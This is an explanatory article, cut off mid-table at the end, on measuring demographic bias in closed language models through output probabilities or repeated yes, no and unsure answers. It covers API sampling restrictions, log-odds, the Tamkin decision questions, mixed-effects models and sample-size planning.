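# Measuring bias in closed language models from yes, no and unsure answers instead of output probabilities

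## The two measures, and what closed models still reveal

A language model is a program that reads a text and predicts how it continues. Companies use such models to help make decisions about people, such as whom to lend to or interview, and an auditor may want to know whether the answers depend on a person's sex, race or age. The usual test is to ask the same question about people from different groups and compare the results. A probability measure compares the probability the model gives "yes" for each group. An answer measure compares how often the model returns "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each group when asked the question many times.

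Anyone can compute both measures for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Most of the strongest models are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights private and sells access through an API that lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. An auditor of a closed model has only what the API returns, and the leading APIs began returning less during 2026.

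### One loan question, asked twice

Suppose a bank puts this question to a model: "The applicant is a 41-year-old man who runs a bakery. He repaid an earlier loan on time and now asks for $30,000 to replace an oven. Should the bank approve the loan? Answer yes or no." An auditor writes a second version with "woman" and "she" in place of "man" and "he", and changes nothing else. This is a group swap. The decision questions of Tamkin and colleagues, described in the next section, are built the same way. Bias here means a difference that a group swap makes in the model's answers.

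This definition is convenient because the auditor does not need to know whether the loan is a good one. The two applicants are alike in every stated respect except their group, so they should get the same answer. Some other definitions compare error rates between groups, which requires knowing who went on to repay, and others look for stereotypes in a model's free writing. A group swap does not detect when a model marks applicants down for a career break or a postcode, since these details are the same in both versions of the question.

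The model reads the question as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the point where its reply begins, it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next. Call the logit of "yes" a and the logit of "no" b. The softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities:

p(yes) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability p depends only on the difference between the two logits. This difference equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is why many auditors prefer to work on that scale. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so "yes" and "no" seldom account for all the probability, but the auditor can ignore the other tokens without changing the ratio of the "yes" and "no" probabilities.

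Once the model has its probabilities, the software around it has to pick a token. It can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which gives a sampled answer, or it can take the most probable one, which gives the top answer. Say that a − b is 2.0 for the man and 1.5 for the woman. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

| Reading | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
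| Log-odds of "yes" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Output probability of "yes" | 88.1% | 81.8% | 6.3 points |
| Expected "yes" in 100 sampled answers | 88 | 82 | 6 |
| Top answer | yes | yes | none |

A probability measure uses the probabilities computed before the software picks a token, so it needs only one call for each version of the question. An answer measure uses the answers the software returns. Sampling those answers recovers roughly the same gap, but it takes many calls and adds some random error. Using only the most likely answer misses the gap in this example, because both applicants' probabilities are well above 50%.

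The same bias can change the top answer for a weaker application. If a − b is 0.2 for the man and −0.3 for the woman, the gap in log-odds is still 0.5, but the probabilities are now 55.0% and 42.6%, so the top answer is "yes" for the man and "no" for the woman. An auditor who collected only top answers would report no bias for the strong application and a reversal for the weak one, even though the log-odds gap is the same in both.

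An API that reveals output probabilities returns them as natural logarithms, or logprobs. For the man, these would be −0.127 for "yes" and −2.127 for "no", and subtracting the second from the first gives the log-odds of 2.0. According to Google Cloud's reference page *Generate content with the Gemini API*, for example, a request can ask for the logprobs of up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. That is usually enough for a yes-or-no question.

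### Temperature, top-p and hidden reasoning

Temperature, written T, is one of two settings that change the draw. It divides the logits before the softmax, so the exponent in the formula becomes −(a − b)/T. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the bakery applicants' chances rise to 98.2% and 95.3%, and the gap shrinks from 6.3 points to 2.9. At T = 2 the chances fall to 73.1% and 67.9%, a gap of 5.2 points. An auditor can therefore learn little from a gap in counted answers without knowing the temperature.

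As the temperature approaches zero, the sampled answer becomes the top answer. Google Cloud defines a temperature of 0 as always selecting the most probable token, but warns that responses can still vary slightly. Users can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw, but Google promises only a best effort to repeat the same response.

The other setting, top-p, excludes improbable tokens before the draw. The software adds up token probabilities from the highest down until the sum reaches the chosen value, then drops the remaining tokens. This can widen the gap between two sets of answers. With top-p at 0.85, the man always gets "yes", because its probability of 88.1% is enough to reach the threshold alone. For the woman, "yes" has a probability of 81.8%, so "no" stays in the draw and she gets "yes" about 82 times in 100. The difference grows from 6 points to 18, so an auditor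 who can set top-p should leave it at 1.

Many current models complicate the picture further, because they write out a stretch of reasoning, often hidden from the customer, before they reply. The probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning text r that happens to come first:

P(yes) = the sum, over all possible r, of P(r) × p(yes | r)

In a reasoning model, the reasoning has often determined the answer before the model writes its final word. If 88 in 100 reasoning texts end in favour of the applicant and 12 against, the probability given by the logprob at the final word would be near 100% or near 0%, depending on which text the model wrote on that call, and rarely 88%. Repeated calls sample the reasoning along with the answer, so counting the answers estimates the overall probability across reasoning texts. Losing access to logprobs therefore matters less when auditing a reasoning model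 than it first appears.

### What the APIs returned in late 2026

The table is current as of the start of December 2026. "Unconfirmed" means that the provider has made no statement covering that model. The quickest way to check is to send a single test request.

| Model | Output probabilities | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | no |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | apparently, with reasoning off | apparently, with reasoning off |
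| GPT-6.2 Astra | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes, by a user's report; past users only | yes |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite | no | ignored |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen, Neon | unconfirmed | no |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | no | default values only |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

**OpenAI** ties both kinds of access to reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it replies. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, any request with an effort other than "none" must leave out temperature, top_p and the logprob settings. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none". Astra's specification, *GPT-6 Astra*, likewise lists efforts from "low" to "max". Auditors have therefore had no probability measure for Astra, the flagship of the GPT-6 family, since OpenAI announced it on September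 3, 2026 (the date is from the model directory LLM Reference). The guide does not list Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, and the older GPT-6 Sol, do support a reasoning effort of "none". So do the GPT-5.6 models, according to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. OpenAI's wording implies that all of these models still return logprobs with reasoning off, but OpenAI does not promise it. GPT-6.1 Terra runs at medium effort by default, so a bank that keeps the default is using a model that reasons before it answers. Logprobs that an auditor collects from Terra with reasoning off may not predict what the bank's applicants get.

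Google added access to log probabilities (logprobs) and then removed it from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, on July 16, 2025. About a year later, J_Kvt reported in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that neither model returned them on Vertex AI or Google AI Studio, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this is intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

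A forum reply is weak evidence of a company's policy, and Google's formal documentation does not settle the question. The Gemini reference quoted above still describes the logprob fields but does not list which models fill them in, so an auditor who relied on it could plan a study around data that the model does not return. A second thread supports the reply. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary found no logprob fields in Google's newer Interactions API, and the answer was again that Google intended the omission. The omission matters more now that Google has made the Interactions API its default interface, as The Decoder reported in *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*, although the older interface still works.

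Google Cloud's migration checklist for Gemini 4 lists settings to remove from old code. Logprobs are not on it, which could mean that they work or that Google considered them already removed. The second explanation seems more likely, given what happened with Gemini 3.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is an unreliable fallback. On September 18, 2026, Google limited the 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, so a newly hired auditor may not have access. Access can also lapse without notice. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, another forum thread, a developer described a request for 2.5 Flash logprobs that worked one day and returned an error the next. Anyone who still has access should collect and store all the readings early in an audit.

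Google closed off the sampling settings in stages. In *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a guide to a model from May 2026, Google only advised strongly against changing the default values. It deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k (a cap on how many tokens the model can sample from) on July 21. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, released that day, the API ignores all three, and Google warned that future generations would return an error. Gemini 4 is the first such generation. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list general availability for Argon on October 13, Carbon on November 10, Hydrogen on November 12 and Neon on November 18. In the migration checklist for all four, Google tells developers to remove the sampling settings. It also rules out requesting several candidate answers in one call, so an auditor now has to make a separate call for each answer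 and pays for the question each time.

**Anthropic** has not offered logprobs for its Claude models, and the features it lists for Claude Opus 5 do not include them. As late as Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, it let customers adjust sampling by setting either temperature or top_p, but not both. That ended with Claude Opus 4.7, which was released on April 16, 2026, according to the developer Kim in *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic states that Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error for any non-default temperature, top_p or top_k.

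No equally direct statement covers Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, but records for related models suggest the same is true of them. LiteLLM is software that passes requests on to many providers, and its documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* records the same error for that model. Reasoning is also becoming harder to avoid. Customers can turn it off on Opus 5 at "high" effort or below, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes it as always on for those two models.

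### Auditing with settings that nobody can change

An auditor who cannot choose the temperature can still ask the same question a hundred times. Each call samples a new answer, so the share of "yes" answers estimates how often an applicant would get a "yes" under the provider's settings. The estimate fairly describes what customers get because the bank cannot choose the temperature either.

When auditors could set the temperature to 0, one call was nearly enough to find the top answer. Now they have to ask repeatedly and take the most common reply, which may take many calls for a borderline applicant. Google suggests replacing the temperature setting with explicit rules in a system instruction (text that precedes every question), but this suits an audit poorly because it changes the prompt being tested. The top answer is also less relevant than it was. It represented the result from an application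 that takes one deterministic reply, and that option is not available to applications built on Opus 5 or Gemini 4. The bakery owner's result from such an application depends on a single random draw.

The auditor also cannot always work back from counts to logits, because that calculation needs the sampling temperature, T, which the provider may not disclose. For OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2, the unofficial reference *OpenAI Chat Completions* gives a fixed temperature of 1. At that temperature, the counts estimate the model's own probabilities. For Gemini 3 models, Google states only that the model manages its own sampling. If the effective temperature there were 0.5, a log-odds gap of 0.5 between the man and the woman would appear as 1.0 in the answers. The counts would still describe the service's behaviour correctly, but they would not be comparable with counts from a model that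 samples at a temperature of 1.

A setting that an API ignores is more dangerous than one it rejects, because an error stops an old audit script at once. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a request with temperature 0 and samples as usual, and the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, describes the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5. The script runs to the end, and the auditor records sampled answers as if they were top answers. Comparing them with last year's results could suggest that a bias had appeared or vanished when only the method of drawing answers had changed. In the bakery example, the measured gap would go from zero to 6 points. Asking the model a borderline question twenty times before the audit will usually expose the problem, because a roughly even split between "yes" and "no" is far more variation than a true temperature of 0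 should produce.

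## Reading bias from output probabilities

Where an API still returns output probabilities, an auditor can measure the effect of a group swap without counting answers. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for this, which several later audits have adapted. The team worked at Anthropic and tested Claude 2.0. That model is now several generations old and the findings are out of date, but auditors still use the method and the questions.

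### Seventy decisions about a person

Tamkin and colleagues had a language model draft questions on 96 topics, each describing a person and a decision about that person, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or an organ transplant. They read all 96 and kept 70. They dropped questions about children because some versions would have described a 90-year-old child. They also dropped questions where "yes" was not clearly good for the person. If "yes" is always the favourable answer, a higher probability of "yes" means better treatment, and the auditor can average over questions about decisions as different as parole and a refund.

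Each question had blanks for age, race and gender. The researchers used nine ages (20 to 100 in steps of ten), five races (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American) and three genders (male, female and non-binary). That made 135 versions of each question and 9,450 prompts in all. In a second set, a name such as "Jalen Washington" replaced the stated race and gender.

A language model also filled in the blanks in the prompts, and it changed more of the wording than it should have. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, sorted the prompts into groups that should have differed only in race, and found other differences in wording in 91% of the groups. In a question about military recruits, the 60-year-old white woman is "elderly" and the Hispanic woman of the same age is "young". A model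 that reacts to the word "elderly" would then look racially biased. Some prompts also combine details that make no sense together, such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher.

Christian and Mazor dropped five of the 70 questions. "No" is the favourable answer to two of those five, which ask whether to block a caller and whether to suspend an account. They rewrote the rest as fixed templates in which a program changes only the group words and the grammar that depends on them. An auditor should do the same, because one person can check 70 templates in an afternoon but not 9,450 finished prompts. GenderBench's *discrimination tamkin*, which documents a ready-made test built on the original set, describes the lighter remedy of filtering out some of the faulty samples.

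### From token probabilities to log-odds

Reading bias from output probabilities requires the first token the model generates to be its answer. Tamkin and colleagues ended each prompt with the start of a reply that broke off just before "yes" or "no", and recorded the probabilities for the next token. OpenAI's API does not let customers start the model's reply, so for GPT-4.1 Christian and Mazor used a system prompt telling the model to reply with only "Yes" or "No".

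"Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different tokens with separate probabilities. The auditor therefore converts each logprob to a probability and adds up the variants of each answer before comparing "yes" with "no". Suppose that for the man, "yes" has a probability of 0.52, "Yes" has 0.06 and "yes" with a leading space has 0.02, for a total of 0.60. If some of that probability shifted from "yes" to "Yes" in the woman's version, the total would stay the same, but an auditor who read only the lower-case token would report a gap that no applicant would notice. It is best to decide in advance which variants to count, as Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) did for the answers "HIGH" and "LOW" in a test of diabetes predictions, in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*.

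The two families together should hold nearly all the probability, and in the Claude 2.0 study they held more than 0.99 on average. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excludes any question where the valid answers among the top five tokens hold less than 0.90. Checking each question is safer than checking the average, because a high average can hide a few questions with low totals.

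The auditor then normalises, which means dividing by the total for the two answers, and takes the log-odds:

P(yes) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

log-odds = ln(P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))) = ln(p(yes) / p(no))

Here is the whole calculation for one group swap, with invented numbers:

| Quantity | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| "yes", all variants | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| "no", all variants | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| All other tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 |
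| Normalised P(yes) | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Log-odds | 0.693 | 0.847 |

The log-odds gap is 0.15 in the woman's favour, because her odds of a "yes" are 2.33 to 1 and the man's are 2 to 1. An auditor who put the raw 0.60 and 0.63 into the log-odds formula without normalising them would get a gap of 0.13, because that counts the 0.10 that went to neither answer as "no". But normalising discards any probability on "unsure", which matters once the question offers that answer.

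### When "no" is missing from the list

Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek list only the 20 most probable tokens, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025). If the model is nearly certain of "yes", every variant of "no" may fall outside the list. The auditor then cannot read the probability of "no" but can set an upper limit on it. A missing token cannot be more probable than the least probable token on the list, and its probability cannot exceed the total left for unlisted tokens. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used the smaller of these two values. For GPT-4.1, Christian and Mazor used the 20th token's probability for a missing answer, and never found both answers missing at once.

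Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.998 for the man, the 20 listed tokens add up to 0.9995, and the least likely of them has 0.00001. The unlisted tokens share the remaining 0.0005, but none can be more likely than the last listed token, so each has at most 0.00001. Four unlisted variants of "no" would then total at most 0.00004, which puts the man's log-odds at 10.1 or higher. If the woman also has 0.998 for "yes" but "no" appears on her list at 0.0001, her log-odds are at most 9.2. The auditor can then report a gap of at least 0.9 in the man's favour.

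If "no" is missing from both lists, the auditor has two lower limits, and subtracting one from the other gives neither the size of the gap nor its direction. The result would depend on whichever unrelated token came 20th. It is better to mark such a pair as unreadable than to include it in the average. Questions with more than two answers can have several missing options, and *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) warns that sharing the leftover probability equally among them does not set an upper limit on any of them.

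The importance of a missing token depends on the scale. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that answer labels missing from a list of 200 tokens held a negligible share of the probability, so an auditor comparing probabilities can ignore them. On the log-odds scale, they can matter. A "no" at 0.0001 and a "no" at 0.00001 differ by less than 0.0001 in probability but by 2.3 in log-odds.

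Small random variation between calls grows in the same way. Christian and Mazor saw substantial variation in GPT-4.1's logprobs even at a temperature of 0, so they averaged 50 calls for each prompt. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, found a standard deviation below 0.000004 in the probability of "yes" in a trial of 200 prompts. Repeating a few prompts before the audit will show whether one call for each version is enough.

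### Combining the questions in a mixed-effects model

Each prompt now has one log-odds value. To turn 9,450 of them into a score for each group, Tamkin and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates average effects and also how those effects vary from question to question:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

- **y** is the list of log-odds values, one for each prompt.
- **X** records who the person in each prompt is. It has a column for age and columns of zeros and ones for female, non-binary, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American, plus a constant.
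- **β** holds the average effects, which statisticians call fixed effects. The first is the log-odds for the baseline person, a white man aged 60. Each of the others is a discrimination score, the amount that one attribute adds to or takes from the baseline.
- **Z** records which of the 70 questions each prompt belongs to, both alone and in combination with each column for age, race and gender.
- **u** holds the random effects. Some questions get more "yes" answers than others for everybody, and the gap for women may be wider for loans than for visas. These terms capture both kinds of variation.
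- **ε** is whatever remains unexplained in each prompt.

A score of zero means no average difference from the baseline. If the baseline person has a P(yes) of 0.50, a score of +1.0 corresponds to a P(yes) of 0.73. Age scores have a different meaning because the researchers measured age in standard deviations from 60. For ages from 20 to 100, one standard deviation is about 26 years.

The random effects matter for the margin of error because the 135 versions of a loan question are nearly the same text. They are not 135 independent pieces of evidence about loans, let alone about decisions in general. When the gap varies a lot between questions, a model that includes this variation gives suitably wide intervals. Huijzer and Chen used beta regression, which is designed for values between 0 and 1. Their model gave each question its own starting level but not its own group gaps. If the gaps vary,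 its intervals will tend to be too narrow.

The model Tamkin and colleagues fitted has no term for combinations of attributes, such as race with gender. Its prediction for a Black woman is the baseline plus the scores for Black and for female. A bias that affected Black women but neither Black men nor white women would be spread across the two scores.

Most auditors don't need the regression. Since every question appears with every combination of age, race and gender, they can subtract the man's log-odds from the woman's for each age and race, average the 45 differences within each question, and then take the mean across the 70 questions. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 70 question averages divided by the square root of 70. Tamkin and colleagues got very similar estimates and error bars this way. Havinga (2026, *When the Top Answer Decides*) used the simple differences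 as the main result on the same questions, and a mixed-effects model gave the same estimates to three decimal places.

The auditor should also look at the 70 separate results, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average score, while an applicant gets only one of those decisions. When Christian and Mazor compared each prompt with a version that mentioned neither race nor gender, GPT-4.1's log-odds moved by 3.85 on average, regardless of direction.

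### The results for Claude 2.0

Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 gave women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups a higher probability of "yes" than the baseline, a 60-year-old white man. It gave people older than 60 a lower probability. The pattern was similar across most of the 70 decisions. Huijzer and Chen later found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured women, younger people and African-Americans.

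The race and gender gaps shrank when names replaced the stated groups, and the gap for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The names may be part of the reason, since human raters matched only 58% of the Black names to the intended race.

Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the questions in several styles. The gaps stayed in the same direction, but an emotional style widened them and a formal bulleted list narrowed them. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or an instruction to ignore the person's demographics, cut the average score to about 0.15, while the decisions still correlated with the originals at about 0.92.

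The faults in the question set weaken these findings somewhat, because stray words such as "elderly" could explain some of the measured race gap, though probably not all of it. Christian and Mazor made the wording identical and still found significant race and gender effects, although in different models (GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B).

### Why log-odds show what probabilities hide

Tamkin and colleagues chose log-odds because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the baseline person has a P(yes) of 0.95, no other group can score more than 5 percentage points higher, however strongly the model favours it. For small shifts, the change in probability is about P × (1 − P) times the change in log-odds. This multiplier is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.999. The table applies a log-odds shift of +1.0 to four starting probabilities.

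| P(yes) before | P(yes) after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.731 | 23.1 |
| 0.900 | 0.961 | 6.1 |
| 0.990 | 0.9963 | 0.63 |
| 0.999 | 0.9996 | 0.06 |

If an auditor averaged probabilities, the first row would largely determine the result and the last would barely affect it. Near the top of the scale, a shift of +1.0 is easier to understand as a change in the chance of a "no". It cuts that chance to a little over a third of what it was, whether it started at 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

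Output probabilities are often near 0 or 1. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) studied how open-weight models judge whether an action is morally acceptable, and found that P(acceptable) was below 0.1 in 59% of the benchmark items. Shifts in probability were negligible on those items, so Shi measured changes in log-odds, counting "Yes" and "yes" along with the variants of "acceptable".

The advantage disappears if the service rounds its probabilities. Jev, a closed model in Havinga's study, reports them in steps of 0.01, so a probability near 1 can be rounded to 1.00, which has no finite log-odds. Havinga kept every value between 0.005 and 0.995, which caps the log-odds at 5.3 and shrinks any gap close to that limit.

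### Large gaps that change no decision

A bank could fairly object that a large gap in log-odds may make little difference to its applicants. Suppose P(yes) is 0.999 for the man and 0.9973 for the woman. The log-odds gap is 1.0, twice the gap in the bakery example, but the most likely answer is "yes" for both. If the model's answer were sampled 10,000 times for each applicant, he would get about 10 refusals and she would get about 27.

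Shi's experiments also show that a large shift in output probabilities can have little effect on accuracy. Shi changed a model's internal activations, which raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.0 on average in one group of questions. Accuracy across all the questions rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%. If "acceptable" starts at a probability of 5%, adding 2.0 to its log-odds raises it to 28%, so the top answer is still "unacceptable".

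Averaging the gaps across questions makes the problem worse. Suppose nine out of ten questions show no gap, and in the tenth the probability of "no" is 0.0002 for one group and 0.00001 for the other, a gap of 3.0. The average gap is then 0.3, about the same as the gap between a 50% and a 57% chance of approval, even though nobody in the test had a realistic chance of refusal.

The case for keeping the log-odds is that an audit tests a few invented applicants, while the bank will assess many real ones, some of them much closer to the point where the answer changes. In the bakery example, the gap did not change the top answer for the strong application, but the same gap changed the woman's from "yes" to "no" for the weaker one. Havinga's later results fit this account. Across six models, only one of the pairs whose top answer changed with gender had both answers at 75% confidence or more.

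This argument works only if the gap carries over from easy cases to close ones, which it may not. In Claude 2.0, the direction of the gaps was fairly stable across decisions, but their size changed with the style of the question. An auditor can test whether the gap carries over by weakening the application in steps, with a missed repayment or a larger loan, until the man's P(yes) is near 0.5, and then measuring the gap again. If the gap persists, women with borderline applications will lose loans that men would get. Otherwise, the gap at 0.999 has little bearing on the bank's decisions. Until someone has run that test, an audit should report a log-odds gap only alongside the baseline P(yes).

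## Counting answers, and how many calls it takes

An auditor who has only the answers can measure either the share of "yes" among repeated sampled answers or the share of questions whose top answer is "yes". The two measures can give very different results for the same model, and both take many calls when the gap is small.

### The share of "yes" in repeated answers

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p, and the auditor asks K times. If each call is an independent draw, the observed share of "yes" has

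average = p

variance = p(1 − p) / K

The first line means the estimate is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero over many audits. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of one audit's error. With p at 0.5 and 100 calls, it is 5 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many calls.

To compare two groups, the auditor adds the two variances. The bakery applicants had true probabilities of 88.1% and 81.8%, a gap of 6.3 points. With 100 calls for each version, the standard error of the gap is 5.0 points, so about one audit in ten would show a gap in the wrong direction.

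Counting answers works only if the calls are independent. They would not be if a provider stored replies and reused them for identical requests, as Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a study of repeated testing.

At a temperature other than 1, the share of "yes" answers is an unbiased estimate of the probability at that temperature, not at temperature 1. If the auditor knows the temperature T and the model answers without reasoning first, multiplying the log-odds of each share by T converts them to the temperature 1 scale. At T = 0.5, the man in the bakery example gets "yes" 98.2% of the time. The log-odds of that share is 4.0, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 2.0, his log-odds at temperature 1.

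### Top answers and the 50% threshold

As the bakery example showed, a group swap changes the top answer only if it moves p across 0.5. If p is 0.55 for the man and 0.60 for the woman, both get "yes" and the measured gap is zero, even though their log-odds differ by 0.20. If p is 0.49 for the man and 0.51 for the woman, he gets "no" and she gets "yes", so the measured gap on that question is as large as possible, even though their log-odds differ by only 0.08.

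Over many questions, the top-answer gap therefore depends on the size of the bias and on how many questions lie close to the threshold. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than neutral rewordings did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so very few biographies were close enough to the threshold for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer.

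Top answers can also amplify a bias. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, subtracted one fixed amount from every "yes" logprob and another from every "no" logprob, then took the higher result as the answer. On one set of reading questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The correction was small, but it changed a large share of the answers because so many were near the threshold. A later section reports how much top answers amplify bias in practice.

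Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove sampling noise, because rounding every probability to 0 or 1 can shift the average and increase the variance between questions. For example, if the probabilities of "yes" are spread evenly between one third and 1, sampled answers average 66.7% "yes", but the most likely answer is "yes" for 75% of questions. The variance between questions also rises about fivefold, and extra calls per question cannot reduce it.

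If an API does not allow a temperature of 0, the auditor can take a majority vote among sampled answers instead. This needs few calls only when p is far from the threshold. At p = 0.88, a vote among three answers finds the right top answer 96% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor needs about 270 calls at p = 0.55 and about 6,800 at p = 0.51.

Majority votes over a few calls also distort the gap. If two prompts get the same answer with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60, a best-of-three vote turns the 5-point gap into 7 points and a best-of-21 vote turns it into about 15, even though both prompts have the same most likely answer. A report that uses majority votes should state how many calls each vote used.

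### How many answers one comparison needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap, and detects a gap of the planned size 80% of the time. For two groups with true shares p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed from each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

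| True shares of "yes" | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 5 | 0.20 | 1,560 |
| 41.3% and 58.7% | 17.3 | 0.70 | 130 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 | 0.70 | 2,300 |
| 99.8% and 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.69 | 23,500 |

The last three rows have nearly the same gap in log-odds, but the bottom row takes about 180 times as many answers as the row with shares near 50%. For small gaps, n is roughly 15.7 / (p(1 − p)g²), where g is the gap in log-odds, so n rises steeply as p approaches 0 or 1.

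The bakery gap would take about 500 answers for each applicant at a temperature of 1, 570 at 0.5 and 1,200 at 2.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a calculation, made with planning software, that distinguishing 50% from 57% takes 796 observations per condition. The formula above gives 793. The researchers used 796 only as a rough guide because the calculation assumes independent observations, and they planned to collect repeated answers to the same prompts.

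### Intervals for small counts

Getting no "yes" in 20 calls doesn't show that the true rate is zero, since a model with a true rate of 14% would produce that result about 5% of the time. The textbook 95% interval, which is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't reflect this uncertainty. When the observed share is 0% or 100%, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

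Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated yes/no results. Even with 100 results, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. They recommend two replacements that are just as easy to compute:

- **The Wilson interval** is a standard formula available in most statistics software.
- **The Beta interval** starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S "yes" answers in K calls, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + K − S) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

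With 0 "yes" answers in 20 calls, both intervals run from about 0% to 16%. To compare two groups on one question, the auditor can draw a few thousand values from each group's Beta distribution, subtract them in pairs and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Miller recommends the textbook interval for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands of results. The disagreement matters to an auditor mainly for single questions, where 20 or 50 calls are common and the share is often close to 0% or 100%.

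### Differences between questions and noise within them

Most audits average the gap over many questions, which adds a second source of uncertainty. The true gap varies from question to question, so a different choice of questions would have given a different average. Miller separates this variation from the sampling noise within each question. The formula was written for two models answering the same questions, but it also fits one model answering a man's version and a woman's version:

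variance of the average gap = [ω² + (σ_m² + σ_w²) / K] / n

Here n is the number of questions, K is the number of calls for each version, and ω² is the variance of the true gap across questions. σ_m² and σ_w² are the averages of p(1 − p) for the man's and woman's versions. More questions reduce both the sampling noise and the error that comes from the gap varying across questions, while more calls reduce only the sampling noise.

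Suppose p is near 0.5 throughout and the true gap has a standard deviation of 5 points between questions. Then ω² is 0.0025 and the noise is 0.5/K, so the two are equal at K = 200. With fewer calls, most of the uncertainty comes from the random draws. The table applies this to an audit with 70 questions.

| Calls per version | Total calls | Standard error of the average gap | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
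|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 8.5 points | 23.7 points |
| 10 | 1,400 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 7,000 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 28,000 | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 140,000 | 0.65 | 1.8 |

With unlimited calls, the detectable gap in the last column would still be 1.7 points. Going from 200 calls to 1,000 takes 112,000 extra calls in total and lowers the detectable gap by only 0.6 points.

An auditor does not know ω and has to estimate it by subtracting the variance due to sampling noise from the variance of the observed gaps. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate the corresponding quantities for coding tests, but that is too few here. With three calls per version, the noise variance is 0.167, and the random error in estimating the total variance from 70 questions is about 0.029, more than ten times the variance of 0.0025 that a 5-point spread produces. A pilot needs at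 least 50 calls per version to begin to detect a 5-point spread, though a much larger spread would take fewer.

### When to buy questions and when to buy calls

The calculation below reverses the previous one, for an auditor who wants to detect an average gap of 5 points with 80% power.

| Calls per version | Questions needed | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
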